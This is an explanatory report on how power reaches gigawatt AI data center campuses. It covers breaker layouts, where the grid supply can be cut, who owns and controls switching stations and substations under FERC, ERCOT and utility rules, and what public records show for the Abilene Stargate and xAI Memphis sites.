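# Grid disconnection points and substation ownership at gigawatt AI campuses

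## How power reaches a gigawatt campus and where it can be cut

The data centers on a gigawatt AI campus together draw about a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, or MW) of electricity, mostly to run and cool the processors that train and run AI models. The power arrives over high-voltage transmission lines and passes through yards, transformers and switches before reaching the servers. Parts of this equipment may belong to a utility, the site's developer or the company that runs the data centers. People disconnect sections of it for maintenance and in emergencies, and automatic devices disconnect sections after a fault.

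Disconnecting the whole campus from the grid usually means opening a small group of high-voltage circuit breakers in the yard where the grid's lines meet the campus's own circuits. Which breakers, and how many, depends on how the yard is wired, and opening only some of them could leave half the campus running.

### From the transmission line to the rack

Large customers connect to the grid at different voltages. *Speed to Power*, a Berkeley Lab report on connecting large loads (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), lists three levels: the distribution system that serves ordinary streets, the sub-transmission system above it, and the high-voltage transmission system. Each may have a different owner. The boundaries between levels also vary from place to place. In California, distribution ends at 60 kilovolts (kV) for one big utility and at 115 kV for another.

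A gigawatt load belongs at the top of this range. Dominion Energy Virginia, a utility in the eastern United States, considers a transmission connection for any load over 20 MW. Its *Facility Interconnection Requirements* (2026) name 230 kV as the preferred voltage for loads above 100 MW and reserve the 500 kV network for bulk transfers. Elsewhere, a campus may connect at 345 kV, the voltage used in the examples below.

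The transmission lines end at a switching station, a yard where breakers connect or disconnect lines without changing the voltage. In one of Dominion Energy Virginia's standard layouts for a load of 100 MW or more, the utility cuts an existing line and loops both ends into a new switching station beside the customer's substation. Power traveling between distant parts of the grid then passes through this station at the campus fence, and the utility will want that flow to continue even when the campus is off.

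Short high-voltage circuits run from the switching station to the campus substation, where transformers lower the voltage to a medium level, such as 34.5 kV. Feeders (cables or overhead lines) then carry the power to the buildings. The utility's equipment ends and the customer's begins at the point of interconnection, which is set by contract and lies somewhere between the high-voltage lines and the transformers.

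Each building receives its feeders in switchgear, a row of metal cabinets that hold breakers for the building's circuits. More transformers then lower the voltage to a few hundred volts. Much of the equipment draws its power through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries with electronics that takes over when the incoming power fails. Finally, power supplies in each rack, or cabinet of servers, convert alternating current to the low-voltage direct current that chips use. *Powering the AI Factory*, a self-published white paper by jasonagee, describes a shift from 480-volt alternating current to 800-volt direct current in AI data centers. That shift would replace equipment near the servers and leave the high-voltage yards mostly unchanged.

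### What the devices do

A circuit breaker is a switch that can interrupt both the current of a circuit under load and the much larger current of a short circuit. A disconnect switch is used to isolate equipment, and the National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) describes such switches as having only a limited ability to interrupt current. The breaker therefore opens first to stop the current. The disconnect switch then opens and leaves a visible gap, which shows a crew that their side is not connected to the live one. Opening an ordinary disconnect switch on a loaded campus circuit would risk drawing an arc across the gap, with current still flowing through it.

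A transformer changes voltage but does not interrupt the current. For the same power, reducing the voltage tenfold raises the current about tenfold. When a breaker cuts a transformer's supply, all the equipment it feeds loses power unless another transformer can feed the same equipment.

A protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency and sends a trip signal to a breaker when a reading passes a set limit. The campus's power does not flow through the relay. The simplest arrangement uses one relay scheme and one breaker. For a customer on a single branch off a transmission line, Texas-New Mexico Power's *Facility Interconnection Requirements* (2025) specify one transmission breaker on the branch. It isolates faults there and, where required, disconnects the customer when the grid's frequency or voltage falls too low.

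Opening a breaker cuts power only if current has no other path around it. Dominion Energy Virginia prohibits a bypass switch around the main interrupting device on a customer's transformer, because current flowing through the bypass would have no primary relay protection. But it accepts a second interrupting device in parallel with the first. When both are in service, both have to open to cut power through them.

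### How much current the breakers carry

Grid power travels on three conductors at once. For a balanced load the current in each conductor is

I = P / (√3 × V × power factor)

where P is the power in watts, V is the voltage between any two of the conductors, and the power factor is the fraction of the apparent power (roughly, volts times amperes) that does useful work. A well-behaved data center has a power factor close to 1. Take 0.98.

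At 345 kV: 1,000,000,000 / (1.732 × 345,000 × 0.98) ≈ 1,710 amperes (A).

At 34.5 kV: 1,000,000,000 / (1.732 × 34,500 × 0.98) ≈ 17,100 A.

Power factor has little effect on the current within the normal range. TNMP requires customers at transmission voltage to maintain a power factor of at least 0.95, and at that limit the current for a gigawatt at 345 kV rises only to about 1,760 A. Voltage has a large effect. *Substation Bus Configurations & Substation Design Recommendations*, from PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, gives 2,000 A as the typical continuous rating of a line terminal and its equipment at 345 kV. One such terminal could carry the full gigawatt with about 15 percent of its rating to spare. At 230 kV the current would be about 2,560 A, so the load would need at least two 2,000 A terminals.

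At 34.5 kV, no single feeder can carry close to a gigawatt. If each carried an illustrative 600 A, it would deliver about 35 MW, and the campus would need 29 feeders with none in reserve. Someone cutting the site off at medium voltage would therefore have to open dozens of feeder breakers, or a smaller number of main breakers between the transformers and the feeders. At transmission voltage, a few breakers control the same power.

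### Why one breaker is rarely enough

By the arithmetic above, a 1 GW campus at 345 kV could be supplied through a single breaker. Grid planners dislike this arrangement because one failure would drop the entire load at once, leaving the grid with a sudden surplus of generation that pushes its frequency up. *PGRR Comments* (2024), which ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, filed on its own draft planning rules, raises this concern about projects larger than 1 GW. ERCOT's largest connection request in 2022 was for 1 GW, but by 2024 it was regularly receiving requests and inquiries for 2 to 4 GW.

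The text recommended for approval in ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2025) bars layouts in which certain single events would cut supply to more than 1,000 MW of load. These events include the loss of one line or transformer, and the loss of two circuits that share the same towers. Google proposed striking the limit. ERCOT replied that the grid needs one, but conceded that the figure was based on an existing study and offered to revisit it when newer studies were done. A campus of exactly 1 GW would comply even with a single connection, so the limit forces only larger sites in Texas to split their supply.

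Dominion Energy Virginia's threshold is much lower. On its network at 230 kV and below, it requires reinforcement if one of its standard planning events would disconnect more than 300 MW of load. A gigawatt campus on that network therefore has to spread its load over several supply points, or over circuits that do not fail together.

The operator also has a reason to avoid a single connection, because one failed breaker or one maintenance job would take the whole site off the grid. Dominion Energy Virginia uses a ring of four breakers for a load of 100 MW or more with two customer transformers. The ring keeps the customer connected if a transmission line is lost, and keeps power flowing between the lines if there is a fault on the customer's circuit.

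### A ring of six breakers

In the simplest kind of yard, which Sheikh (2025) calls a single bus in *Substation Components*, every circuit connects to one common conductor through its own breaker. Operators can easily disconnect the campus by opening the breaker on each incoming grid line, but a fault on the common conductor takes down every circuit.

A ring bus avoids this by arranging the breakers in a closed loop. Each line or campus circuit joins the loop between two breakers. The National Research Council describes the ring as a cheap layout, with only one breaker per circuit, that suits yards of three to five circuits. Consider one slightly larger, with two grid lines (L1 and L2) and four campus circuits (F1 to F4) of 250 MW each. The numbers in parentheses are the breakers:

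L1 – (1) – F1 – (2) – F2 – (3) – L2 – (4) – F3 – (5) – F4 – (6) – back to L1

Opening breakers 1 and 2 takes campus circuit F1 out of service and leaves the other three supplied. If a fault occurs on line L1, relays open breakers 1 and 6, and line L2 feeds all four campus circuits, provided it can carry the load.

Opening the four breakers between the grid lines and the campus circuits (1, 3, 4 and 6) cuts off the whole campus. Breakers 2 and 5 can stay closed because they only connect one dead campus circuit to another.

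Opening three of the four breakers will not disconnect the campus. If breaker 1 stays closed, L1 continues to feed F1, and half the campus stays on. The other half might stay on too if the campus's circuits are connected downstream, because the one remaining breaker could carry the full 1,710 A at 345 kV. Transformer capacity would probably set the limit before the breaker did.

Opening the four breakers also breaks the connection between L1 and L2 through the yard. If the utility looped a line through the site, other customers may depend on that path. In the recommended Texas text, ERCOT asks that a large load with no generator alongside it have one or more breakers that can isolate the load without interrupting flow on the transmission lines. On a plain reading, the ring above would not comply by itself. It would need another breaker on each campus circuit, outside the ring. Another option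 is to place the two grid lines next to each other in the ring, in the order L L F F F F. Then only two breakers separate the lines from the campus, and the breaker between the lines can stay closed. But if that breaker failed internally, both lines would drop and the campus would lose its grid supply, which is a good reason to keep the lines apart.

Rings also become less dependable when part of the loop is open. If breaker 4 is out for maintenance and a fault occurs on L1, relays open breakers 1 and 6. F3 and F4 then lose power even though L2 still works, because no closed path connects them to L2. PJM warns that larger rings are more likely to split this way.

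Operators can also cut off the same campus by opening the remote ends of both L1 and L2, at the stations those lines come from. The ring then loses power even if all six of its own breakers are closed. At each remote station the line probably sits between two breakers, as it does in the ring, so operators may again have to open four. This works only if nothing else feeds the ring. A third line would keep it energized, and so could a generator whose controls allow it to run without the grid. Kahrl and Frick describe sites where a generator sits behind the customer's meter or shares the customer's point of interconnection. For large loads that share a site with a generator, ERCOT asks for breakers that can isolate the load without isolating the generator.

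Remote opening also cuts off the line's supply to any other customers connected through taps along its length. Dominion Energy Virginia may require an extra breaker to limit the number of tapped loads to four.

### The breaker-and-a-half yard

Bigger yards often instead use two parallel common conductors, or buses, connected by rows of three breakers called bays. Each bay holds two circuits, one on either side of the center breaker, so there are one and a half breakers per circuit. According to the National Research Council, a fault on either bus interrupts no circuit, and the failure of one breaker interrupts at most two. A ring can be expanded into this layout as circuits are added.

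The placement of circuits again determines how many breakers someone must open. PJM advises against putting two circuits that feed the same location in one bay if a single stuck breaker would trip both. The National Research Council suggests bringing source lines in on one side of the bays and taking load circuits out on the other. In a substation that follows both recommendations, with four grid lines and four campus circuits, each of the four bays holds one of each. Opening the four center breakers then cuts off the campus while the grid lines stay joined through their own bus, which is the result called for in the Texas text. This layout needs twelve breakers, where a ring would use eight. If one bay had its grid line on the other side, that line would still feed the campus through the second bus.

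### Possible cutting points

Someone could cut the power at several places, including the switching station. The table applies to a campus with the six-breaker ring described above and no generator connected on its grid side. In every row of the table, batteries and generators downstream of the cut can keep equipment running.

| Where | What someone opens | What it stops | What it leaves running |
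|---|---|---|---|
| Remote line ends | The breakers at the far end of both grid lines | All grid supply to the campus, to other customers tapped off those lines, and any flow through the yard | The rest of the grid; on-site generation and batteries |
| Switching station | The four breakers between a grid line and a campus circuit | All grid supply to the campus, and the path between the two lines through the yard | Both lines, live up to the yard; on-site generation and batteries |
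| Campus substation | The breaker ahead of each transformer, or the main breaker behind it | The part of the campus behind that transformer; the whole campus only if every transformer loses its supply | The switching station and the flow between the lines; load that can draw on another transformer |
| Feeder | One medium-voltage breaker | Supply through that feeder, about 35 MW in the example above | The other feeders, and any building with a second feeder in service |
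| Building | The main breakers in the building's switchgear | Grid power to one building | Every other building; equipment in that building on batteries or generators |

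## Who owns the switching station, the substation and the breakers

Whoever owns a breaker usually decides when it opens. In a common arrangement for large campuses, a utility owns the switching station and its grid-side breakers, while the developer or operator owns the campus substation and its customer-side main breakers. The point of interconnection lies between the switching station and the substation. Either party can disconnect the campus from the grid by opening its own breakers, but neither can restore the supply while the other's are open, because the current passes through both sets.

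Other arrangements move the point of interconnection, or put a landlord or a power plant between the utility and the company running the AI models. Whoever paid for the equipment may not be the one who controls it.

### Paying for a station without owning it

Someone has to pay for each piece of equipment, hold title to it, maintain it and decide when to switch it. One company may do all four, but contracts often divide these roles among several companies.

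A customer can pay the full cost of a switching station through a contribution in aid of construction, which is a payment toward equipment that the utility will own. The utility builds the station and takes title to it. Because the utility has put in none of its own money, regulators generally do not let it earn a return on the station or charge other customers for building it. The customer has no right to enter the yard and no authority over the breakers unless the contract grants them.

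Alternatively, the utility pays for construction and recovers the money through its rates. If the campus then turns out smaller than planned, or never opens, other customers may have to cover the shortfall. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission in the United States, addressed this problem in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). FERC preliminarily found that PJM needs a standard cost recovery agreement. The party buying transmission service for a campus would commit to a minimum contribution and back it with financial security. FERC would base the minimum on the megawatts requested, even if a campus that requested 1,000 MW used only 600 MW. The contribution would go toward the utility's costs without giving the campus a share of the equipment.

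Some utilities already have such agreements. FERC cites comments about a construction agreement between Amazon and the utility AES Ohio, in which AES Ohio committed to counting the data center's payments toward its transmission costs to protect other customers.

The same division applies to smaller equipment. If a customer fails to maintain the agreed power factor, TNMP may install correction equipment at the customer's expense. The customer also pays to maintain the data circuits that link its site to the utility, though either party may do the work. Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the central United States, has the transmission owner install a device at a large load to take rapid measurements of the grid, and the customer pays for it.

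Operating control is the authority to decide when a breaker opens or closes. The transmission operator, whose control room runs the transmission equipment in the area, normally has that authority over a utility's switching station. TNMP makes each party responsible for operating, maintaining and repairing what it owns unless an agreement provides otherwise. A developer could therefore own a substation and hire a contractor or the utility to run it.

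Even a customer that operates its own breakers must follow TNMP's switching and tagging rules for activities at the connected facility. These rules govern how crews operate and label equipment. The utility can change them but must notify customers in advance, and the customer must train its staff in them.

### Five ownership arrangements

The table shows where the boundary would normally fall in each arrangement. A contract can put it elsewhere.

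| Arrangement | Point of interconnection | First breaker on the grid side | First breaker on the campus side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility owns the switching station and the campus substation | Beyond the transformers, on the medium-voltage feeders | Utility's feeder breakers | Site operator's main breakers in each building |
| Utility owns the switching station; customer owns the campus substation | On the high-voltage circuits between the two yards | Utility's breakers in the switching station | Customer's breakers ahead of the transformers |
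| Developer builds the switching station and transfers it to the utility | On the same high-voltage circuits | Utility's breakers, after the transfer | Customer's breakers ahead of the transformers |
| Developer or third party keeps the campus substation and leases the site to the AI company | On the same high-voltage circuits | Utility's breakers in the switching station | Landlord's breakers, unless the lease gives control to the tenant |
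| Campus connects behind a power plant's own connection | Between the power plant's yard and the grid | Transmission owner's breakers | Power plant's breakers; the campus has its own breakers further in |

When the utility owns both the switching station and the substation, it owns every high-voltage breaker on the site, and the point of interconnection moves to the campus side of the transformers. The site operator can still disconnect its buildings from the grid, but only at medium voltage, one feeder at a time.

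When the utility and the customer each own a yard, both have high-voltage breakers. Dominion Energy Virginia's side-by-side layout suits this division. In the six-breaker ring described above, the utility would own all six breakers and could cut off the campus by opening four. The customer would own another breaker at its end of each of the four campus circuits. Opening the customer's four breakers would also disconnect the campus but leave the ring closed, so power could keep flowing between the two grid lines.

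A developer would find it harder to keep the ring itself. Under TNMP's definitions, an end-user facility serves only load and does not carry power from one point on the transmission system to another. A ring that joins two grid lines does carry power between them, so on a plain reading it is not an end-user facility. A developer that kept the ring would be asking to connect a transmission facility, and TNMP starts planning studies for those only after confirming that the applicant is registered with ERCOT as a transmission service provider. This obstacle does not apply to a campus substation at the end of its own circuits.

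A developer may build the switching station and then transfer it to the utility. The developer hires the contractor and buys the equipment, normally to the utility's specifications, and the utility takes title once the station passes inspection and testing. Developers choose this route to control the construction schedule. The developer's contractor runs the yard during construction. After the transfer, the utility operates the breakers as it would in a station it built itself, so a public announcement that a developer is "building the switching station" is weak evidence of who will control the connection when the campus is running.

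When an AI company rents finished buildings from a developer, the developer may sign the connection agreement with the utility and own the substation. The utility's control room would then deal with the developer or its contractor. The AI company would control its servers and perhaps the switchgear in its buildings, but it might have no authority over any high-voltage breaker, in which case it would have to ask the developer to disconnect the whole campus at the substation. The lease could instead give the AI company operating control of the substation while the developer kept ownership.

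The customer for transmission service may be yet another company. Wilson and Li (2026) explain in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* that this customer is generally the company supplying electricity to the campus, although it is sometimes the campus itself. An obligation that FERC places on the "transmission customer" may therefore fall on a supplier that owns no equipment at the site. The supplier would need its own contract with the campus to pass the obligation on.

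When a campus connects behind a power plant, the transmission owner's breakers may not be enough to cut off its power. FERC defines co-located load as load physically connected to a generating facility on the generator's side of its point of interconnection. It used this definition in the PJM proceeding and again in its *Order Instituting Proceeding* (2026) for CAISO, the grid operator for most of California. If the transmission owner opens its breakers at the point of interconnection, it disconnects both the plant and the campus from the grid, but the plant may still be able to supply the campus. Cutting the campus off from both the grid and the plant also requires opening the breakers between the campus and the plant, which normally belong to one of the two companies on the site.

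A campus co-located with a power plant may also draw some power from the grid. FERC directed PJM to offer services under which a co-located load limits how much it takes from the grid, and FERC notes that these customers must have controls or protection systems to enforce the limit. Someone must buy transmission service on the campus's behalf even if it plans to take nothing from the grid, in which case the amount is 0 MW. The controls that enforce the limit may not be able to disconnect the campus from the plant.

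### What the connection standards require

Utilities publish the technical conditions that a customer must meet before connecting. TNMP's requirements (Revision 11, dated June 6, 2025) do not specify who owns the breaker in the standard design described above, so the utility and the customer must settle that in their individual agreement.

Generators at a campus can feed current into a short circuit on the transmission system. Where TNMP's equipment does not isolate such a fault, TNMP requires the connecting party to provide, own and maintain the relays and breakers that stop the site's contribution. A campus with large gas turbines would contribute much more current than one with only servers and cooling equipment, so campuses with on-site generation tend to have customer-owned breakers.

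This protective equipment must include a disconnecting device between the site and the transmission system, at a place both parties agree on. The device must be able to interrupt load, which rules out an ordinary disconnect switch. TNMP does not specify that the device must have a lock or leave a visible gap. The utility's separate switching and tagging rules, or the connection agreement, could require both.

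The meter's location doesn't reliably show where ownership changes. TNMP owns the billing meter and may measure power at the point of interconnection or elsewhere. If it measures elsewhere, the readings are corrected to what they would have been at that point. A customer may add its own check meters on its side. Finding out who owns a particular breaker requires the diagram or equipment list in the connection agreement.

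Access to the yards is partly mutual. Customers must let TNMP inspect their facilities before they go into service and again as needed, and TNMP can refuse the connection if a facility does not meet electrical or legal requirements. Each party may also observe the other's tests of equipment that could affect its own reliability. These rights do not authorize either party's crew to operate the other's breakers.

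A utility's requirements can extend to equipment on the customer's side. Dominion Energy Virginia's ban on bypass switches, for example, limits how customers may arrange the circuit around a device they own.

Remote control varies more. TNMP installs a remote terminal unit, a device that must at least report the real and reactive power flowing to the site. The utility's control room can then see the load, but it cannot open the customer's breakers. That would require SCADA, a system for remote monitoring and control. TNMP may require SCADA after its connection studies, so the agreement for a particular campus could add it.

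Under SPP's rules, as FERC describes them, the party registering a large load must be able to disconnect it remotely and must make that capability available to the transmission operator. The rules apply to new loads, or increases in load, of at least 50 MW connected above 69 kV, and to those of at least 10 MW at lower voltages. They require the ability to disconnect the load, so either party could own the breaker.

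PJM's rules don't require transmission customers to let it disconnect large loads remotely. In June 2026, FERC questioned whether PJM's tariff, the document that sets the terms for using the transmission system, could remain reasonable without such a requirement. FERC envisaged charging the customer directly for the disconnection equipment and setting conditions for its use, such as emergencies.

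Even without a remote-disconnect rule, a utility that owns the switching station can usually disconnect the campus from its own control room if its breakers have SCADA. Such a rule helps most where using the utility's own breakers to disconnect the campus would also interrupt other customers. In the six-breaker ring, remote control of the customer's four breakers would let the transmission operator disconnect the campus while keeping the grid lines connected to each other.

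Standards also differ on what happens after a breaker opens. TNMP warns customers that some equipment may reclose automatically after a disturbance, and it makes them responsible for protecting their own equipment from any resulting damage. If a generator becomes disconnected, however, the utility keeps the connecting switch open until it approves reclosing. A campus with its own generation could come under both provisions, so its agreement needs to specify which breakers may reclose automatically.

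### Why developers want their own substations

Saving time is a strong reason for a developer to own its substation. SPP told FERC that large customers often ask for transmission service within months of when they plan to start operating, while utilities designed their planning processes for slow and predictable growth. WATT and Advancing Modern Powerlines, two groups that promote newer transmission technology, told FERC that a large load may take only one or two years to build. A developer that owns its substation can use the same design at several campuses and order transformers and breakers before the utility has finished its studies, but ordering early risks buying equipment that doesn't suit the final connection.

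Transformers are a particular concern because replacements are slow to arrive. TNMP's engineers cite this delay and the expense of replacement in advising against loading bulk power transformers above their nameplate rating. A developer that buys its own transformers can reserve a place in the manufacturer's queue and keep a spare on site. If the utility owns the substation, the developer depends on the utility's purchasing schedule and spares.

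Owning the substation does not speed up the utility's work, which includes building or extending the switching station and making any upgrades needed elsewhere on its network. A finished substation cannot deliver grid power until a live line reaches it, although the developer may be able to use it to distribute power from on-site generation. FERC observed that large customers often need to connect sooner than utilities can complete traditional network upgrades, and it asked PJM to consider newer equipment that gets more capacity out of existing lines.

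The owner also takes on work that a utility would otherwise do: testing relays, maintaining breakers, keeping trained staff available and coordinating outages with the utility. In return, it can schedule maintenance around its own computing load and decide which building loses power first. That control may be worth the expense for a company planning to add buildings for several years, but a tenant with a single building has less to gain.

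### Who may build and own the connection

In October 2025 the U.S. Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider new rules for connecting large loads to the interstate transmission system. One proposed principle, reproduced in Bradley's *Faster Interconnections for Large Loads Are Coming* (2026), would have given large loads the same "option to build" as generators, or an equivalent one. Under FERC's standard agreement, a generator that uses this option can build certain facilities that the transmission provider would otherwise build. It then transfers control of them to the provider, along with ownership unless the parties agree otherwise. A similar option for data centers would mainly have changed who managed construction, since the utility would normally still have taken ownership of the switching station.

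The proposal met objections. NASUCA's *Reply Comments* (2025), filed by the national association of state consumer advocates, quote a warning that letting large customers build upgrades to the shared network raises "significant reliability concerns." The argument is strongest for a station that carries other customers' power, because poor work there could cause outages well beyond the campus. It is weaker for a substation that serves only the campus, although a fault there can still disturb the grid. The National Law Review also predicted lawsuits, because parties have often gone to court over the scope of the existing option.

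On June 18, 2026, FERC responded with six orders instead of a national rule, addressed to PJM, SPP, CAISO and the grid operators for New England, New York and a large part of the Midwest and South. In a statement attached to the PJM order, FERC Chairman Laura Swett said these operators together account for nearly two-thirds of the load subject to FERC-regulated rates. ERCOT did not receive an order, so the orders do not cover campuses on its grid.

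In the PJM order, FERC addressed how to study large loads, how to recover the costs, what services to offer flexible customers and how to connect generators that serve large loads nearby. Its preliminary findings include neither an option for large loads to build their own connection facilities nor a rule on who must own those facilities. Wilson and Li's summary of the six orders includes neither.

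Ownership therefore still depends on existing arrangements. In PJM, a customer applies for a physical connection to the local transmission owner, which has its own studies and requirements. Wilson and Li report that transmission owners also manage load connections in CAISO. FERC left states their authority over siting and construction for the campus project itself. A developer that wants to own its substation, or to build a switching station and transfer it later, still has to negotiate with the utility under the rules that apply locally.

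The orders could make those negotiations easier to follow. FERC considers it reasonable for a study to take no more than 60 to 90 days and to end with a report listing the necessary network upgrades and any facilities the customer must pay for directly. The report would also estimate cost and construction time. A developer would then know fairly early what the utility planned to build and how much of it the developer would pay for, but the connection agreement would still have to establish who would own and operate each breaker.

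These findings were preliminary. FERC gave PJM and its transmission owners 60 days to defend the existing tariff or explain what changes would fix it, and said it would consider requests for a pause of up to 90 days. It said the proceeding was not meant to disrupt existing commercial arrangements, so a campus with a signed agreement would probably keep its present division of ownership. The option to build could still return, because FERC left the Energy Secretary's proposal open for possible further action, according to Wilson and Li.

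## What public records show at named campuses

Public documents about a large AI campus usually name the utility and give the size of each substation. They seldom identify who owns the breakers, and almost never who decides when to open them. Developers publicize capacity in megawatts and completion dates, but the connection agreements and leases that determine ownership and control tend to stay private.

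Power arrangements vary across the six projects. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe is building two neighboring campuses, one used by OpenAI and the other intended for Microsoft. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's xAI buys power from the city's utility. Amazon and Microsoft each plan a West Texas campus that would open with its own gas plant and no grid connection, so neither would have a utility breaker that could cut its power. Another OpenAI campus, in Shackelford County, Texas, would get power from hundreds of gas engines.

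### Who does what at Abilene

OpenAI uses the first Abilene campus, known as Stargate Abilene, but relies on other companies for its connection to the grid. TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* reports that Lancium, an energy and infrastructure company, finds the land and provides the power infrastructure, Crusoe builds the data centers, and Oracle and OpenAI equip them.

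Crusoe leases the land from Lancium, according to Baxtel's industry directory entry, *Lancium*. *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers and power projects, lists Oracle as the leaseholder and OpenAI as the end customer. On these accounts, at least three contracts separate OpenAI from Lancium's equipment: OpenAI's contract with Oracle, Oracle's lease, and Crusoe's lease from Lancium. To get the campus disconnected at high voltage, OpenAI would probably have to send a request through Oracle and Crusoe to Lancium, unless one of the contracts gives it a more direct right.

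The utility is AEP Texas, part of American Electric Power (AEP), and the campus is on ERCOT's grid.

### Two substations at two voltages

The contractor Mortenson built the campus's two substations and describes their history on its project page, *Abilene Data Center Development*. The smaller one connects at 138 kV and can supply 200 MW. Mortenson started work on it in May 2022 and enlarged it in the second half of 2024, partly by moving in a transformer from another substation.

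The larger substation connects at 345 kV and can supply 1 GW. Mortenson began building it in the second quarter of 2025 and energized the first of its five main transformers on December 19 of that year. By March 10, 2026, all five were live. Three were temporary because the permanent units had not arrived, and Mortenson expected to finish replacing them by October 2026.

Together the substations can supply 1,200 MW, which matches the figure in Lancium's *765 kV* (2025), a presentation filed with the Public Utility Commission of Texas in March 2025. Lancium told the commission that AEP and ERCOT had fully approved the project. Splitting the supply between substations keeps each one within 1,000 MW, the most ERCOT wants a single event to disconnect, though Lancium did not give that as a reason.

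Disconnecting this campus from the grid requires opening breakers at two voltages. If someone opened only the 345 kV breakers, up to 200 MW could still arrive through the smaller substation.

Lancium also described the substations as "highly interconnected" and said this made the supply more reliable, but its slides do not show whether the links run through the campus's own circuits or through AEP's network. If they run through the campus's circuits, the 138 kV substation might be able to feed buildings that normally depend on the other one. Links through AEP's network would help AEP keep both substations supplied but would not let one replace the other.

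The 345 kV substation has a spare transformer that stays in service. It also has a transfer bus, an extra shared conductor for moving load from one transformer to another. Mortenson included both so that crews could replace transformers with little interruption to the customer. They also make it harder to cut power to part of the campus by accident or by opening a single transformer's breaker. If one of the five transformers is the spare, the other four would each carry 250 MW at full load.

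The Baxtel directory states that Lancium owns the campus's electrical infrastructure, which would include the campus substations. A directory entry is weaker evidence than a title document or a connection agreement, but this one agrees with TechRepublic's account of Lancium's role. Mortenson mentions transmission and interconnection work it did for AEP, which would fit the common arrangement in which the utility owns the switching station but does not prove it. Neither the owner of the switching station nor the company with operating control of the campus substations is public.

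Lancium has experience controlling large loads remotely. It told the Texas commission that its software was managing hundreds of megawatts, and that it had delivered the first "controllable load resource" consisting only of load. ERCOT uses that term for a customer that adjusts its consumption in response to the grid operator's instructions. Lancium did not say whether its software would control any equipment at Stargate Abilene.

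### How many lines reach Abilene

The number of transmission lines supplying the campus is also uncertain. T&D World's *American Electric Power & Lancium* (2026) lists five 345 kV lines and two 138 kV lines running through the AEP substation. It announces a September 2026 conference session in which AEP engineers and Lancium staff were due to discuss rebuilding the 1980s substation while a Lancium data center project was built next to it.

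Those voltages match the two supplies at Abilene, but the listing does not name the town. Lancium's 2025 presentation shows that the company was developing other Texas sites, so some or all of the seven lines may belong to another site.

According to the session description, AEP could not take even half of the substation out of service during the work, because ERCOT needed it to operate the regional system. This illustrates why ERCOT asks for breakers that isolate a large load without interrupting the lines.

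### The gas plant at Abilene

Crusoe has built a gas plant beside the data centers. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, September 2026) gives its capacity as 300 MW. Lancium's 2025 presentation announced 360 MW, and Cleanview found the same figure in permit documents. The lower figure may be a rounded or usable output, but neither Crusoe nor Saxena has explained the difference. Cleanview concluded from satellite images that Crusoe finished building the plant in January 2026, after 13 months.

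Accounts of the plant's purpose conflict too. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*, an investigation of air permits in Texas, reports that the site's permits cover 10 gas turbines and 62 backup diesel generators. The permits allow the turbines to run continuously, but Crusoe told Floodlight that it would use them only for backup. Floodlight's thermal images showed one turbine running in late March 2026, which is compatible with Crusoe's statement because operators also run backup machines to test them.

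Saxena's article gives stronger evidence that the plant was used regularly. Chris Dolan, Crusoe's chief data center officer, said on September 16, 2026, that the plant was supplementing limited utility power while the company waited for more grid capacity. Crusoe was using both grid electricity and its own generation for the campus's first 1.2 GW. Dolan's account is later and more specific, so it is the better guide to how the plant was operating in September. Cleanview expects the turbines to become backup once the full grid connection is available, so Crusoe's two statements could describe different stages of the project.

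Dolan's comment also shows why a substation's size is a poor measure of the power available to a campus. All five main transformers at the 345 kV substation had been live since March, but AEP may still have needed to finish lines or other equipment elsewhere before it could deliver the full amount, or Crusoe may have been waiting for permission to draw more. There is no public figure for how much grid power the campus could take in September.

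*OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a profile by the research group Epoch AI, cites Oracle's earnings call of September 10, 2026. Oracle reported that six of the Abilene campus's eight buildings, with 618 MW, had been "delivered to the customer." Epoch AI interprets this figure as IT power, which goes to the computing equipment and excludes cooling. Each building would then have 103 MW of IT power, and all eight would have 824 MW.

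Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings entered operation around November 1, 2026. Oracle had not given a date, so Epoch AI based its estimate on how quickly an earlier building had progressed in satellite images. Because the date is an estimate, 618 MW of IT power remains the best confirmed figure. A 300 MW gas plant could supply just under half of that, not counting the power needed for cooling. The plant's controls determine whether it would keep running if the grid supply stopped.

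### Microsoft's campus next door

Crusoe planned to expand the Abilene campus for OpenAI and Oracle, but the expansion went to Microsoft instead. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* lists two buildings with 336 MW of IT power each. As of July 25, 2026, neither was operating. Epoch AI expects them to open in September and November 2027, based on completion dates in regulatory filings. Crusoe had targeted mid-2027 for the first building, according to Converge Digest's *Crusoe plans 900 MW campus in Abilene to support Microsoft workloads*.

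The Microsoft buildings would have far more generation relative to their load than their neighbor does. Chase Lochmiller, Crusoe's chief executive, announced 900 MW of new on-site generation, about a third more than the buildings' planned IT power of 672 MW. Converge Digest describes a dedicated power plant with batteries. Floodlight reports that the Abilene developers have applied for a permit for 41 more turbines and 18 more diesel generators, probably for this expansion.

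Converge Digest says the batteries would provide "grid resilience," which suggests the campus will have some grid connection. The voltage, the point of interconnection and the owner of any substation are not public. Baxtel adds only that the buildings stand on land Lancium bought in 2025.

The companies have not said whether the two Abilene campuses will share circuits. If they do, and if the Microsoft plant can run without the grid, OpenAI's buildings might still be able to draw power from Microsoft's generators after AEP disconnected both campuses from its network. Separate circuits would rule that out. A diagram in the connection agreements would show whether the campuses share circuits, but no one has published it.

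### xAI and its utility in Memphis

The records for Colossus, xAI's first Memphis data center, come largely from the utility Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW). MLGW distributes power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company. MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025) reports how much power xAI had requested, how much it was receiving and which work it had paid for.

xAI asked for 300 MW in two steps of 150 MW. The TVA board approved the initial 150 MW, and in 2025 the site was receiving it through two substations. An existing MLGW substation supplied 8 MW and a newly built one supplied 142 MW. MLGW's *xAI Update* (2025), with a May 5 date in its file name, gives the same split. MLGW expected to deliver the other 150 MW by December 2025 if the TVA board agreed and xAI's contractors finished another substation in time.

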